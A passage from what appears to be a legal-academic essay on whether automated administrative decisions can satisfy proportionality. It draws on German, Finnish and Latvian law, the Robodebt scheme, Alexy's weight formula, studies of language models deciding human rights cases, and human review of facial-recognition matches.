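A legislature can carry out the proportionality test itself, as the German parliament did with the curfew. If its statute names the facts that matter and attaches a single consequence to them, whoever applies the statute only has to establish the facts. An official who found the result too harsh would have no lawful power to change it, so replacing that official with software removes no balancing. If the result is disproportionate, the fault lies in the statute, and having an official apply it would not correct that.

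This argument defeats a general requirement that a person decide every case. But it assumes that the rule leaves nothing to weigh and that the software applies the rule the legislature wrote. Both fail more often than one might expect.

### Traffic lights, speed cameras and tax bills

A red light restricts freedom of movement, and nobody decides whether a particular driver should have to stop. Danovskis (2025) writes in *The Use of Automated Decision-Making Systems by the Government in Latvia* that Latvian lawyers class traffic lights as administrative acts addressed to everyone at the junction, which makes them perhaps the first automated decisions in the country's administrative law. The wait is short and the rule treats all drivers alike, but a traffic light can't make an exception for a car with a woman in labour, as a police officer could. German law makes up for this by accepting necessity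 as a justification, so a driver who carefully crosses on red in a real emergency commits no offence.

Speed cameras are a harder test because they single out one vehicle. Officials in Latvia can usually choose a fine within a range, but for offences caught on camera, the law sets the fine at the minimum for the offence and requires the vehicle's owner to pay it. Setting it at the minimum is a sensible way to compensate for the lost discretion, since nobody will consider whether the driver had an excuse.

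Latvian law has allowed these fines without an official's signature since 2013, but officials still check them by hand. The cameras misread number plates, more often in fog or rain, and Danovskis explains that getting the first decision right costs less than handling the appeals. Officials check only the facts, because the statute has already settled whether the fine is fair.

People probably accept automated tax bills because the amount follows from figures they supply or can check, and two competent officials with the same figures should arrive at the same tax. The bills' mildness cannot be the reason, since tax can take far more money than a speeding fine. Finland's tax administration issues at least 14.5 million automated decisions a year, about 5 million of them on individuals' ordinary income tax.

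### How much may a law generalise?

A rule that sorts people into categories will treat some of them badly. German constitutional law sets fairly precise limits on how much of this is acceptable. The Federal Constitutional Court lets parliament generalise and base rules on the typical case, especially in tax and social law, where authorities handle millions of cases. But the resulting hardships must be difficult for parliament to avoid, affect relatively few people, and not be very serious. The court developed these limits mainly under the right to equal treatment, since a generalisation treats unlike people alike, though they raise questions similar to those in the balancing step of proportionality.

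A generalisation can also go out of date. For decades, German tax offices charged interest of 0.5 percent a month on tax that they assessed late. Market interest rates then collapsed, and in 2021 the court held that the flat rate had been unconstitutional for periods since 2014, because it no longer realistically reflected what taxpayers gained by paying late. The tax offices' computers had applied the rate correctly throughout, and officials doing the calculations themselves would have applied the same rate. This supports the argument from rules, because only parliament or a court could correct the mistake.

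Even a good general rule needs an exception for the few people it burdens much more than parliament intended. German tax offices can reduce or waive a tax if collecting it would be inequitable in the individual case, and the Federal Constitutional Court has accepted that the constitution may require such relief. The court has also said that if a law needed so many waivers that it no longer applied generally, the law itself would be unconstitutional, so a hardship clause cannot make an unsound rule constitutional.

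This suggests that software can apply the general rule, as long as the rule causes only mild hardship and only in a few cases. But deciding what is inequitable for one taxpayer is a discretionary judgement, which German law does not let software make on its own.

### Section 35a

Section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act draws this line by ruling out full automation where an authority has discretion or a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when it can choose the outcome, for example whether to order the demolition of an illegal garage. It has a margin of assessment when it judges whether the legal conditions for a decision are met and the courts review that judgement only in part, as they do with exam marks. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, report an interpretation that parliament wanted to limit full automation to situations that computers can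 easily handle and courts can fully review.

Section 35a alone does not permit any automated decision, because each field needs its own provision. One such provision, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* in Bavaria's online collection of laws, lets public broadcasters send fully automated notices about the household broadcasting fee. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that authorities have otherwise made little use of full automation, although software that prepares or suggests decisions is common.

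The tax and social security codes instead allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case, and the authority chooses whether to automate, as Guckelberger (2024) explains in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*. German tax returns contain a free-text field where taxpayers can explain anything unusual, and an official must then deal with the point.

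This looks like the better design for proportionality, because it depends on whether the person's case is unusual as well as on what kind of power the authority has. A companion rule in the Administrative Procedure Act has a similar purpose. It requires an authority that uses automatic systems to take account of facts the person reports if they matter in the individual case and the automated procedure would not have discovered them. A bill in the Landtag Baden-Württemberg copied this rule into state law.

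The weakness of section 35a is that a decision can require much weighing even when the authority has no discretion. German trade law obliges an authority to ban someone from running a business if that person is unreliable and the ban is necessary to protect the public. The authority has no discretion, and the courts fully review its finding of unreliability, so the wording of section 35a would not prevent automation if parliament permitted it. Yet deciding whether someone is too unreliable to run a restaurant requires judgement, and the ban may deprive the owner of a livelihood.

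Other critics think the section is too strict. Covilla reports the objection that administrative law already accepted decisions without human involvement, for example when a permit counts as granted because the authority has missed a deadline. But such a permit favours the applicant, even if it may burden a neighbour, so it isn't a model for fines or bans.

### Finland and Latvia

Finland's legislation began with taxpayers' complaints about wrong tax decisions. According to Hirvonen, the deputy parliamentary ombudsman investigated and found that the fully automated process behind the decisions had no appropriate and precise basis in law.

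Since May 2023 the Finnish Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to decide a matter automatically if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed whatever does. The authority decides in advance which types of cases qualify. Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, tells its customers that it sets the rules for such decisions in advance and that no official separately checks the result.

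In Finland, the software may only follow rules that people have written on the basis of the law, which excludes machine learning. Germany's section 35a has no such restriction, as Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen (2025) point out in *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary*, so a German system could in principle learn from data. The argument that a rule written in advance can settle proportionality depends on the Finnish restriction, because parliament cannot have weighed criteria that a self-learning system has since changed.

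Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, which checks whether bills are compatible with the constitution, broadly accepted these provisions. But a sentence in its opinion, Grundlagsutskottet's *Utlåtande GrUU 81/2022 rd* (2022), directly challenges the argument. The committee observed that Finnish authorities' statutory duty to act proportionately can require an assessment of the particular situation even where the law's wording makes its application very clear.

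The committee gave no example, but suppose a statute imposes a penalty on anyone who files a tax return late, and a taxpayer was in intensive care on the day of the deadline. The penalty clearly applies, but charging it would be disproportionate. If officials have a general duty to act proportionately, as in Finland, an official handling this case would have to weigh the penalty against the taxpayer's circumstances.

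The committee also disliked the bill's wording, which seemed to make automation lawful whenever an authority had concluded in advance that cases did not need individual consideration. That conclusion is itself a judgement. Mäntylä and colleagues add that people can miss the discretion in a legal term, and that the designers who turn a statute into software rules may make choices that no one sees as discretion.

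Latvia reached a similar position through its signature rules. A written decision has legal force only if an official signs it, unless a statute makes an exception, so each kind of fully automated decision needs parliament's approval. Parliament has approved speed-camera fines, property tax notices and fines for late tax returns, though the tax authority has not yet built the software for the late-return fines. Danovskis reports that property tax has worked well because the municipalities have no discretion and the registers contain all the necessary data. Municipalities also audit their systems routinely, and officials correct errors that owners report. He also describes a government bill that would ban machine learning in administrative offence cases.

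China's rule is much stricter. According to De Bellis's *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, a comparison of eleven legal systems, Chinese law forbids authorities to base burdensome decisions on technology alone without human oversight. The ban would cover even a correct speeding fine if no person oversaw it.

### The case that no rule foresaw

An official who applies a strict rule can still notice that a birth date is impossible, read the letter that came with the form, phone the person, or ask a superior whether parliament really intended the result. Lawyers would not call these actions discretion, but they are useful, and software does them only if someone has anticipated the problem.

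Finland's government ran into this difficulty when it proposed that tax software should also decide some objections to tax decisions. Taxpayers would have had to enter their claims and reasons precisely enough for the system to process them as structured data. In *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 88/2022 vp* (2022), the same committee (Perustuslakivaliokunta in Finnish) objected that taxpayers would have to prune their evidence and simplify their claims to suit the machine. People in unusual situations have the most to lose from this, because the unusual details will not fit the form.

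The government also wanted to screen the objections with confidential criteria, such as unusually high or low figures. The committee thought this would mean abandoning or severely limiting individual consideration. The criteria could also miss hardship, because the taxpayer in intensive care may have ordinary figures.

If one in 10,000 of Finland's 14.5 million automated tax decisions a year caused a hardship that nobody had foreseen, 1,450 people would be affected, or about four a day. An agency could easily have officials review four cases a day, but it has no way to find them among the millions of others, so it depends on those people coming forward.

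### Robodebt

A mistake in the rule is worse, because software repeats it in every case. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. The right to a benefit depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The scheme compared the earnings people reported to the benefits agency with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match, the agency sent a letter asking the person to explain the difference, sometimes for jobs that had ended years earlier. If the person did not reply, or could no longer find the payslips, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

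A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits. Their earnings average A$1,000 a fortnight over the whole year. The software would treat them as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits and would demand money back, even though every claim had been correct.

Before the scheme, officials followed up such mismatches themselves, often by asking employers for pay records, and handled about 20,000 cases a year. By late 2016, the automated system was producing about 20,000 letters a week.

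In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way had no valid basis. Australia's Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

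Australia has no national bill of rights, and no court asked whether Robodebt was proportionate. Under a European constitution the analysis would have ended at the first step, because no statute allowed the agency to prove a debt by averaging. If parliament had passed one, the scheme would have had a legitimate aim, recovering overpayments, and averaging might have passed the suitability step, since it gives roughly the right answer for people with steady earnings.

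The scheme would have failed the necessity test. The agency could have responded to a mismatch by asking the employer for pay records, as it used to, and demanded money only when the records showed a debt. That would have identified real overpayments more accurately and spared people who owed nothing. The government could have replied that it lacked the staff to do this for hundreds of thousands of people, and courts do sometimes accept that a much costlier alternative is not equally effective. The scheme would then have failed at the balancing step, because it made poor people prove years later that they did not owe money, and charged them when they couldn't.

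Defenders of the argument from rules can fairly say that they did not mean this kind of case. The statute counted income by the fortnight, but officials used an average instead, so the software did not apply the rule that parliament wrote. A test in Estonian law would have exposed the problem. De Bellis reports that an authority there may issue an automated order only if the software can verify the conditions for it. No software can work out fortnightly earnings from an annual total.

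Having a person decide each case would not by itself have prevented this, because an official ordered to use the average would have produced the same debt, only more slowly. But officials also see the results. Colleen Taylor, who worked on these cases, warned the head of her department in 2017 that the agency was claiming money that people did not owe, yet the scheme continued for more than two years. Her experience suggests that people close to the cases can recognise a bad rule quickly, but that this achieves little if they have no power to stop it.

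### When a rule is enough

A rule written in advance can settle proportionality if the burden is low, the facts are clear, and people who suffer clear hardship can be exempted.

| Example | Burden | Facts | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | A short wait | None about the individual driver | Necessity as a justification |
| Latvian speed-camera fine | The minimum fine | Clear once someone has checked the number plate | Appeal to a superior officer, then to a court |
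| German tax assessment | Can be heavy | Figures that the taxpayer supplies or can check | Free-text field, waiver for inequity, formal objection |
| Robodebt | Heavy for people on low incomes | Not available to the software | In practice, only proof that the person had to find |

The conditions are matters of degree, and strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another. Tax can be a heavy burden, but the facts are unusually clear and taxpayers have several ways out. The Finnish committee accepted that the tax authority may charge a late fee of up to €200, which it considered comparatively minor, without a prior hearing unless there is a special reason for one. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer contrast the routine decisions of tax law with police law, which can affect individual freedom so strongly that each situation needs its own analysis.

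The severity of a burden also depends on who bears it. Finland's social insurance institution makes about 70,000 automated decisions a year to stop housing benefit. The sums may be modest, but some recipients cannot pay the rent without them. A legislature that relies on a measure's low severity should therefore consider its effect on the poorest people it covers, not on the average person.

People affected by the rule must be able to reach someone who may depart from it, at least on request, because running the same software again would only repeat the result. The argument from rules thus shows that nobody needs to assess these cases before the measure takes effect, but it still requires that a person be able to decide them at some point. How good a later review has to be is a separate question.

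As written, the German broadcasting fee meets all three conditions. It costs a household less than €20 a month, it depends mainly on who lives where, and the law grants an exemption on request in cases of particular hardship. But officials refused an exemption to a student who lived on less than the welfare minimum, because she had no right to the benefits that normally bring one. They had turned the hardship clause into another rule, under which only people with the right certificate qualified. In 2019 she had to go as far as the Federal Administrative Court to get the exemption.

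## Can a machine weigh the circumstances of one case?

The officials who refused the student an exemption had the power to consider her circumstances and did not use it. People who insist on a human decision usually assume that a person can weigh such circumstances and that software cannot. The EU Court of Justice assumed as much in 2024, when it held without argument that a fair balance requires a natural person. An argument for that position needs three premises:

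1. Balancing has to consider the circumstances of the individual case.
2. Considering them takes judgement, because no rule can list in advance everything that may matter.
3. Only a person has that judgement.

If all three premises are true, only a person can balance, and a fully automated restriction that calls for balancing cannot be proportionate. The first is true only of some restrictions, and the second holds up well. The third is a claim about machines that researchers can test, and their results so far are mixed.

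### When balancing concerns a single case

A legislature can strike the balance for everybody at once rather than case by case, as the German parliament did with the curfew. According to a review of their article on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, the American scholars Re and Solow-Niederman distinguish "equitable justice", in which judges apply the law to individuals within recognised discretion, from "codified justice", in which institutions apply standard procedures to sets of facts. Much of what a modern state does to people is codified justice, and the first premise does not fit it.

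A defender can narrow the premise to cases where the law leaves the outcome open, where someone invokes a hardship clause, or where the state singles out one person. The narrowed premise is convincing, and *Brute balancing, proportionality and meta-weighing of reasons* gives a good account of why. The circumstances of a case can create or remove a reason, or change how much an existing reason weighs. Suppose a jobseeker misses an appointment and the agency wants to cut their benefit. If the agency sent the appointment letter to an old address, its reason for the cut disappears. If the jobseeker has a small child, the reason against the cut gets stronger. Nobody could write down all such circumstances beforehand, so the second premise looks right too.

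### Alexy's weight formula

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that courts have no rational standards for balancing and so weigh arbitrarily or out of habit. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy replied in *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003) that people can grade each side of a conflict and give reasons for the grades. His formula for balancing is the obvious place to start in designing a machine to do it.

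Under what Alexy calls the law of balancing, the more a measure harms one right, the more important its benefit to the competing right or interest must be. To apply it, one grades the interference as light, moderate or serious, then grades on the same scale how badly the competing interest would suffer if the state did nothing. Alexy gives the three grades the values 1, 2 and 4 and divides the value for the interference by the value for the competing interest. If the result is above 1, the right prevails, and if it is below 1, the interference is justified. At exactly 1 there is a stalemate, and the measure stands.

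One of his examples is a case against the German satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks, which the Federal Constitutional Court considered a serious interference with free expression. To rate the harm from "born Murderer", the judges had to understand that it belonged to a running joke in which the magazine gave such titles to many people, including the federal president. They found the harm moderate at most, which gives 4 ÷ 2 = 2, so the magazine won on this point. "Cripple" humiliated the officer and seriously violated his rights, which gives 4 ÷ 4 = 1, so the damages for it stood.

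The complete formula adds two more factors on each side:

weight = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

The subscript 1 marks the restricted right and 2 marks the competing interest. I is the grade. W is the abstract weight, meaning how much a right counts apart from any particular case. The right to life, for example, has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes. R is the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side. Alexy sets it at 1 if they are certain, ½ if they are plausible and ¼ if they are merely not evidently false. The more serious the interference, the more certain the state's factual assumptions have to be.

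### A frozen bank account

Suppose a tax authority's software concludes that a trader probably owes a large tax debt and freezes the trader's bank account for two weeks. If the abstract weights of property and tax revenue are equal, they cancel out. The freeze certainly affects the trader, so R₁ is 1. Losing the money would be serious for the public, so I₂ is 4. But it is only plausible that the trader owes the tax and would move the money abroad, so R₂ is ½. The denominator is 4 × ½ = 2, and the result depends on the grade of the interference.

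| What the freeze does to the trader | Grade | Calculation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trader pays the bills from another account | Light (1) | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 | The freeze is justified |
| The trader pays suppliers late and loses some orders | Moderate (2) | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | Stalemate, so the freeze stands |
| The trader cannot pay wages and has to close | Serious (4) | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 | The freeze is disproportionate |

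A pocket calculator can do the arithmetic. Choosing the row of the table is harder, because someone or something has to find out, for example, that wages are due on Friday and decide how much that matters. Finding out depends on having the information, and an official who has only the tax file is no better placed to do it than the software.

The result also depends on which numbers stand for the grades, even when the facts and the grades themselves stay the same. If the values in the middle row were 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 2 and 4, the result would be 2 ÷ (3 × ½) = 1.33, and the authority would have to release the account. With 1, 3 and 9 it would be 3 ÷ (9 × ½) = 0.67, and the freeze would be justified without a stalemate. Any rising numbers produce the same winner when only two grades are compared, but the distances between the grades matter once the reliability factors are included. Lawyers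 disagree about whether light, moderate and serious are only a ranking or come closer to a scale with real distances. *On Apples and Oranges*, a reply to the legal scholar Niels Petersen, discusses this question, among others.

Alexy uses the numbers in his formula to illustrate a structure and does not claim that they measure anything. He writes that the formula's real premises are judgements about how serious an interference is and how reliable the facts are. He accepts a finer scale with nine grades, from very trivial to very serious, but rejects a continuous one, because people have to be able to understand a grade in order to justify it. This counts against designing a program to score severity on a continuous scale. Such a program could report that an interference has a severity of 0.63, but nobody could explain why it is not 0.62.

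So the formula supports the second premise, since it shows where judgement is needed without replacing it. It does not support the third, because Alexy requires good reasons for each grade, and a machine might supply them. The sceptics' arguments do not support the third premise either. If Habermas were right that balancing has no rational standards, people could not be good at it, and we would need another reason for leaving it to them.

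### How models decide human rights cases

Several lawyers defend the third premise by describing what judging is. Paar (2026), in *Justice Not Found*, grants that AI can present the facts, summarise the evidence and state the law like a judge, but denies that it can effectively take over the judge's role. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Constitutional Adjudication* compares the EU, the United States and several Arab states and concludes that AI cannot replace constitutional judges where they reason about values. But a survey of how courts use AI today is weak evidence of what AI could do. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) instead predicts that models' ability to reason in context will let them recognise when a case calls for a higher principle.

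This is hard to test because no later event shows whether a judge was right to grade an interference as moderate, whereas events after a grant of bail show at least partly whether the court judged the risk correctly. Researchers therefore compare language models' answers with court decisions.

Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, tested seven models (counting GPT-5 twice, at two levels of reasoning effort) on 13 freedom of assembly cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Judges in such cases have to balance, for example, a demonstration against the flow of traffic. The models received the Court's short summary of the facts and had to say whether the state had violated the right, and why. Without further help they agreed with the Court 73 percent of the time. Explaining the Court's test to them made no significant difference. Agreement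 rose to about 96 percent when the researchers also gave them an outline of the decisive questions and precedents, drawn from the Court's guide to its own case law.

That figure is impressive but calls for some caution, since thirteen cases is a small sample. The rulings may also have been in the newer models' training data, as Engel and his co-authors acknowledge. Two older models trained before the rulings also improved, but GPT-5 prepared the outlines for all the models, and its training data may have included some of the outcomes. The guide dates from 2025, so it may also mention some of the rulings unless the researchers removed them. Results also varied widely between models. Without help, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the Court in every case and Gemini 3 Pro in 38 percent.

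Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning more closely in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recent freedom of expression cases from the same court, and three senior law students compared its reasoning with the Court's in 22 of them. The model predicted the outcome correctly in 17 or 18 cases, depending on the instructions. Since the Court had found a violation in 17 of the 22, someone who always answered "violation" would have done about as well. Any accuracy figure from a court where states usually lose needs the same comparison.

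GPT-5.4 went through nearly all the steps of the test, even without being told to. The students' average ratings of its treatment of the steps ranged from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5. Instructions written by a legal expert produced the best reasoning but no better predictions, and across cases the quality of the reasoning was almost unrelated to whether the prediction was right. The students found the greatest weaknesses in the last step, which covers whether the restriction was necessary in a democratic society and therefore includes the balancing.

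In one case, a prisoner in Türkiye complained about a restriction on printouts and photocopies sent to him. The Court found the restriction proportionate because outsiders could hide messages in a large pile of loose pages and staff could not reasonably check them all, whereas officially published books and periodicals did not pose the same risk. GPT-5.4 missed this practical point under both sets of instructions that the students compared, and they gave its balancing 2 points out of 5 each time. One could defend a more protective answer than the Court's, but not one that overlooks the prison's main reason. The model may have missed it partly because it never saw the parties' submissions.

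In another respect, the model's task was easier than an official's. It worked from about 5,000 words of facts per case, which the Court had selected and written up after hearing both sides, whereas software that freezes a trader's account starts from a tax file.

GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 also marked the answers, and they agreed with one another far more than with the students. An agency that checked its balancing software with a second model could therefore be reassured by the model's agreement even if no lawyer would agree.

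### Grades, wording and instructions

Predicting a court's decision tests grading only indirectly. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) come closer to testing it in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*. They asked 26 models and 500 people what number would be reasonable in each of 25 legal situations, though about half of the people gave the ideal number instead. The questions included how many days the government may detain an immigrant before removal, how many minutes a traffic stop should take, how long the police may track a suspect's car without a warrant, and what a city may charge for a permit to demonstrate in a park. The researchers asked each model each question 20 times.

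On the whole, the models' answers stayed within the range of the human ones, but they varied less, and models occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. They also tended to favour the government and companies more than people did, and their answers were closer to those of white, male, older and better-educated participants. The researchers call these results suggestive and want more systematic work. The models also had to answer with a bare number and no reasoning, so the results don't show them at their best. Still, even a small bias matters for proportionality. In the example of the frozen account, a system that graded the closure of the business as moderate would let the authority keep the account frozen.

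GPT-5.4 erred in the other direction, predicting too readily that the state would lose. The two findings are compatible, since a model may predict that a court will rule against the state and still set limits generous to the state when asked for its own estimate. An agency would have to find out which tendency its system shows in the task it is used for.

A model's answer may also change when a question is repeated or reworded. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) repeatedly put identical questions from 500 real disputes to the leading models of the time, and the same model sometimes named different winners. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reworded questions about the meaning of legal terms in nine ways and found every model inconsistent. It warned of "prompt shopping", in which users rephrase a question until they get the answer they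 want. Newer models have replaced those in both studies, so the results cannot show how stable models are now, though the tests are easy to repeat. The study of assembly cases, which used more recent models, found that material in the prompt could change the outcome. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort agreed with the Court in 85 percent of cases without help and in 54 percent after receiving passages from the Court's guide that a search had selected as relevant.

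Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right and translated them into seven other languages. Eleven models, from 2025 or earlier, accepted restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. Instructing a model to be a staunch defender of government authority, or of individual rights, shifted its answers considerably. Better training may remove the effect of language, but it is less likely to remove the effect of instructions, because these systems are designed to follow them. An agency that both imposes the restriction and writes the prompt can influence the model's judgment in a way that it could not influence an independent judge's.

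The choice of model can matter too. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared 40 models with 16 justices of the US Supreme Court on 1,749 cases and placed them all on one ideological scale. Some models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, were near the centre, while a few older or very small ones were more liberal than Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2024) argue that language models cannot eliminate the need for human judgement in constitutional law, and speak of a "law of conservation of judgment". On that view, whoever picks the model and writes its instructions does some of the balancing for all cases at once, usually without knowing any of them.

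### Human judges are inconsistent too

Someone who rejects the third premise can reply that machines should be compared with judges and officials as they are. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) mentions an often-cited study which found that Israeli parole boards granted fewer and fewer requests as a session went on, and more again after a meal break. Critics have objected that the boards did not hear the cases in random order. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional criminal cases, and the judges' sentences varied much more than the models'.

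In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an invented war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the appeal differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges somewhat, while GPT-4o followed precedent. In another experiment, about which state's law applied to a dispute, human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. The AI models made no mistakes, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

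These experiments refute the idea that human judgement is a standard machines must match perfectly, but they are less helpful on balancing. A judge who is swayed by sympathy for the defendant when deciding which precedent applies is making a mistake, whereas a person's hardship is legally relevant to how heavily a measure burdens them. A system that ignores hardship would therefore be useless for balancing, even if it applied precedent reliably.

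*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) found that kind of rigidity. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice, whereas people weighed the two against each other. Newer models have since overtaken these three, so the finding may be out of date. It may also not carry over to proportionality, where the law itself requires the decision-maker to consider hardship. A model that follows the law rigidly might consider hardship for that reason, but the shallow balancing by GPT-5.4 suggests that it might not do so well.

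Consistency can also make errors worse. A system that wrongly grades the loss of a business as moderate will do so every time, and a second model may well confirm the error if models from different companies answer as similarly as Patel and colleagues found. Officials who misjudge the harm from a frozen account err in different ways, and a second official may notice.

Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, which describes Katz's research, lists five standards for judging machines where no single answer is correct: accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness. Proportionality requires both consistency and sensitivity. The decision on the frozen account should stay the same if somebody rephrases the file, but change if wages are due on Friday. An agency could test this cheaply by altering one circumstance at a time in thousands of invented files, which it could not do with its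 own staff. None of these studies has run such a test with a current model on an administrative restriction of this kind.

### Can a machine give reasons?

A balancing decision without reasons is no use to the person affected or to a reviewing court. Current models give good written reasons. In the study of expression cases, every paragraph of the facts that GPT-5.4 cited existed, although it cited too many. But a provider may hide most of the process behind a decision. In each of the three set-ups, GPT-5.4 used more computation for internal reasoning than for the answer, and OpenAI's interface returned at most a short summary of that reasoning and often nothing. Posner notes more generally that the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its decision.

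He also says that there is a gap between how judges justify their decisions and how they actually reach them, so the gap cannot be a decisive objection to machines alone. It may also matter less than it seems, because Alexy asks whether each grade can be justified. A court can examine the stated justification for the frozen account without knowing what went on in the official's head or in the software. But a fluent justification could hide a biased grade, and a single case rarely reveals the bias because most grades are arguable. An auditor would have to compare the grades across many similar cases, which is easier with software than with people.

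### Being able and being entitled

None of this shows that a current model can be trusted to balance alone, but it gives little support to the claim that only a person could ever balance. A premise about what machines can do is also a poor basis for an absolute rule like the CJEU's, because each new model may weaken that premise.

The rule could still be justified if a machine has no right to decide even when it would decide well. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025), Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen call judging by language model politically illegitimate because it cuts off human discretion. Posner's example is a close case that could go either way, which Alexy would call a stalemate: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." His reason cannot be about ability, because a person is no better at flipping coins than a machine.

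## Does a human check make errors rarer?

Apart from the French file-sharing case, judges who require a human check mostly do so because a person is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. The CJEU made the suitability of passenger screening depend on that check. Whether people do catch the mistakes is a question of fact, and the answer depends partly on how many of the software's flags are wrong.

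### A million travellers

Suppose a million travellers pass through a screening system, and 100 of them are wanted by the police. The software flags 90 of the 100, but it also wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everybody else, or about 5,000 people. Of the roughly 5,090 flags, 90 (1.8 percent) are correct.

An official now reviews each flag before anyone acts on it. A careful official approves 90 percent of the correct flags and 5 percent of the wrong ones. A hurried official approves 95 percent of both.

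| | Real targets still flagged | False positives still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| With a careful official | 81 | 250 | 24% |
| With a hurried official | 86 | 4,750 | 1.8% |

The careful official spares 4,750 innocent travellers but misses nine real targets. The hurried official achieves almost nothing, because rejecting correct and incorrect flags at the same rate leaves the share of correct ones unchanged. A log of that official's roughly 250 rejections could still look like proof of independent judgement.

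If an official keeps a share a of the right flags and a share b of the wrong ones, review changes the odds that a flag is right from 90 to 5,000 to 90a to 5,000b. The improvement therefore depends only on the ratio a/b, which is 18 for the careful official and 1 for the hurried one. The ratio would have to be about 56 for half of the remaining flags to be right. An official who keeps 90 percent of the right flags could then keep at most 1.6 percent of the wrong ones.

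Real systems run into the same difficulty whenever they look for a few people in a large crowd. In the EU's passenger screening, at least five in six matches were wrong. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, reports in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces and got one alert, which was false. The error rate per face scanned was excellent, even though the only alert was wrong.

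Police forces tend to publish the false alert rate that makes them look better. When the Metropolitan Police used facial recognition in Croydon on 9 January 2026, one of nine alerts was false, or 11 percent. The force's table gives a false alert rate of 0.01 percent for that day because the force divides the one false alert by the 7,720 people who walked past.

### What London's officers did with 42 matches

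Between 2016 and 2019 the Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition ten times. Software compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and officers in a control room decided whether each match was credible before colleagues on the street stopped anyone. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes the last six tests, which researchers watched from beginning to end.

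The software produced 42 matches that Fussey and Murray could analyse. Officers rejected 16 and believed 26. They lost four of those people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that eight of the 22 matches were right and 14 were wrong.

The check did some good. Of all the matches, 19 percent proved right, compared with 36 percent of those that led to a stop. If every rejected match was wrong, the officers discarded 16 false positives and acted on 14, or almost half. They may have done worse, since nobody checked the identities of the people whose matches they rejected. If equally good reviewers had screened the flags among the million travellers and kept every real target, the share of correct flags would have risen from 1.8 to 3.7 percent.

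The officers were also slow to start disagreeing with the software. They believed the first seven matches they had to judge, and only one was right. They first overruled a match midway through the third observed test. They heard in briefings that human judgement was critical, but at one briefing an officer also said the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system".

The officers had little time to think. At the first site, a matched person would walk past the street team within seconds of the alert. Officers sometimes radioed a description while still discussing the match, and each time colleagues tried to stop the person. When officers in the van disagreed, they came to adopt a policy of intervening. Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene".

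In the last test, officers on the street also had handheld devices that received the alerts directly. The force meant this partly as a second check, but the street officers never rejected a decision to stop someone and often overruled a decision not to. They started five stops themselves, and three were mistakes. In one of the three, five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street. The control room judged that match not credible, but by then the officers had stopped him.

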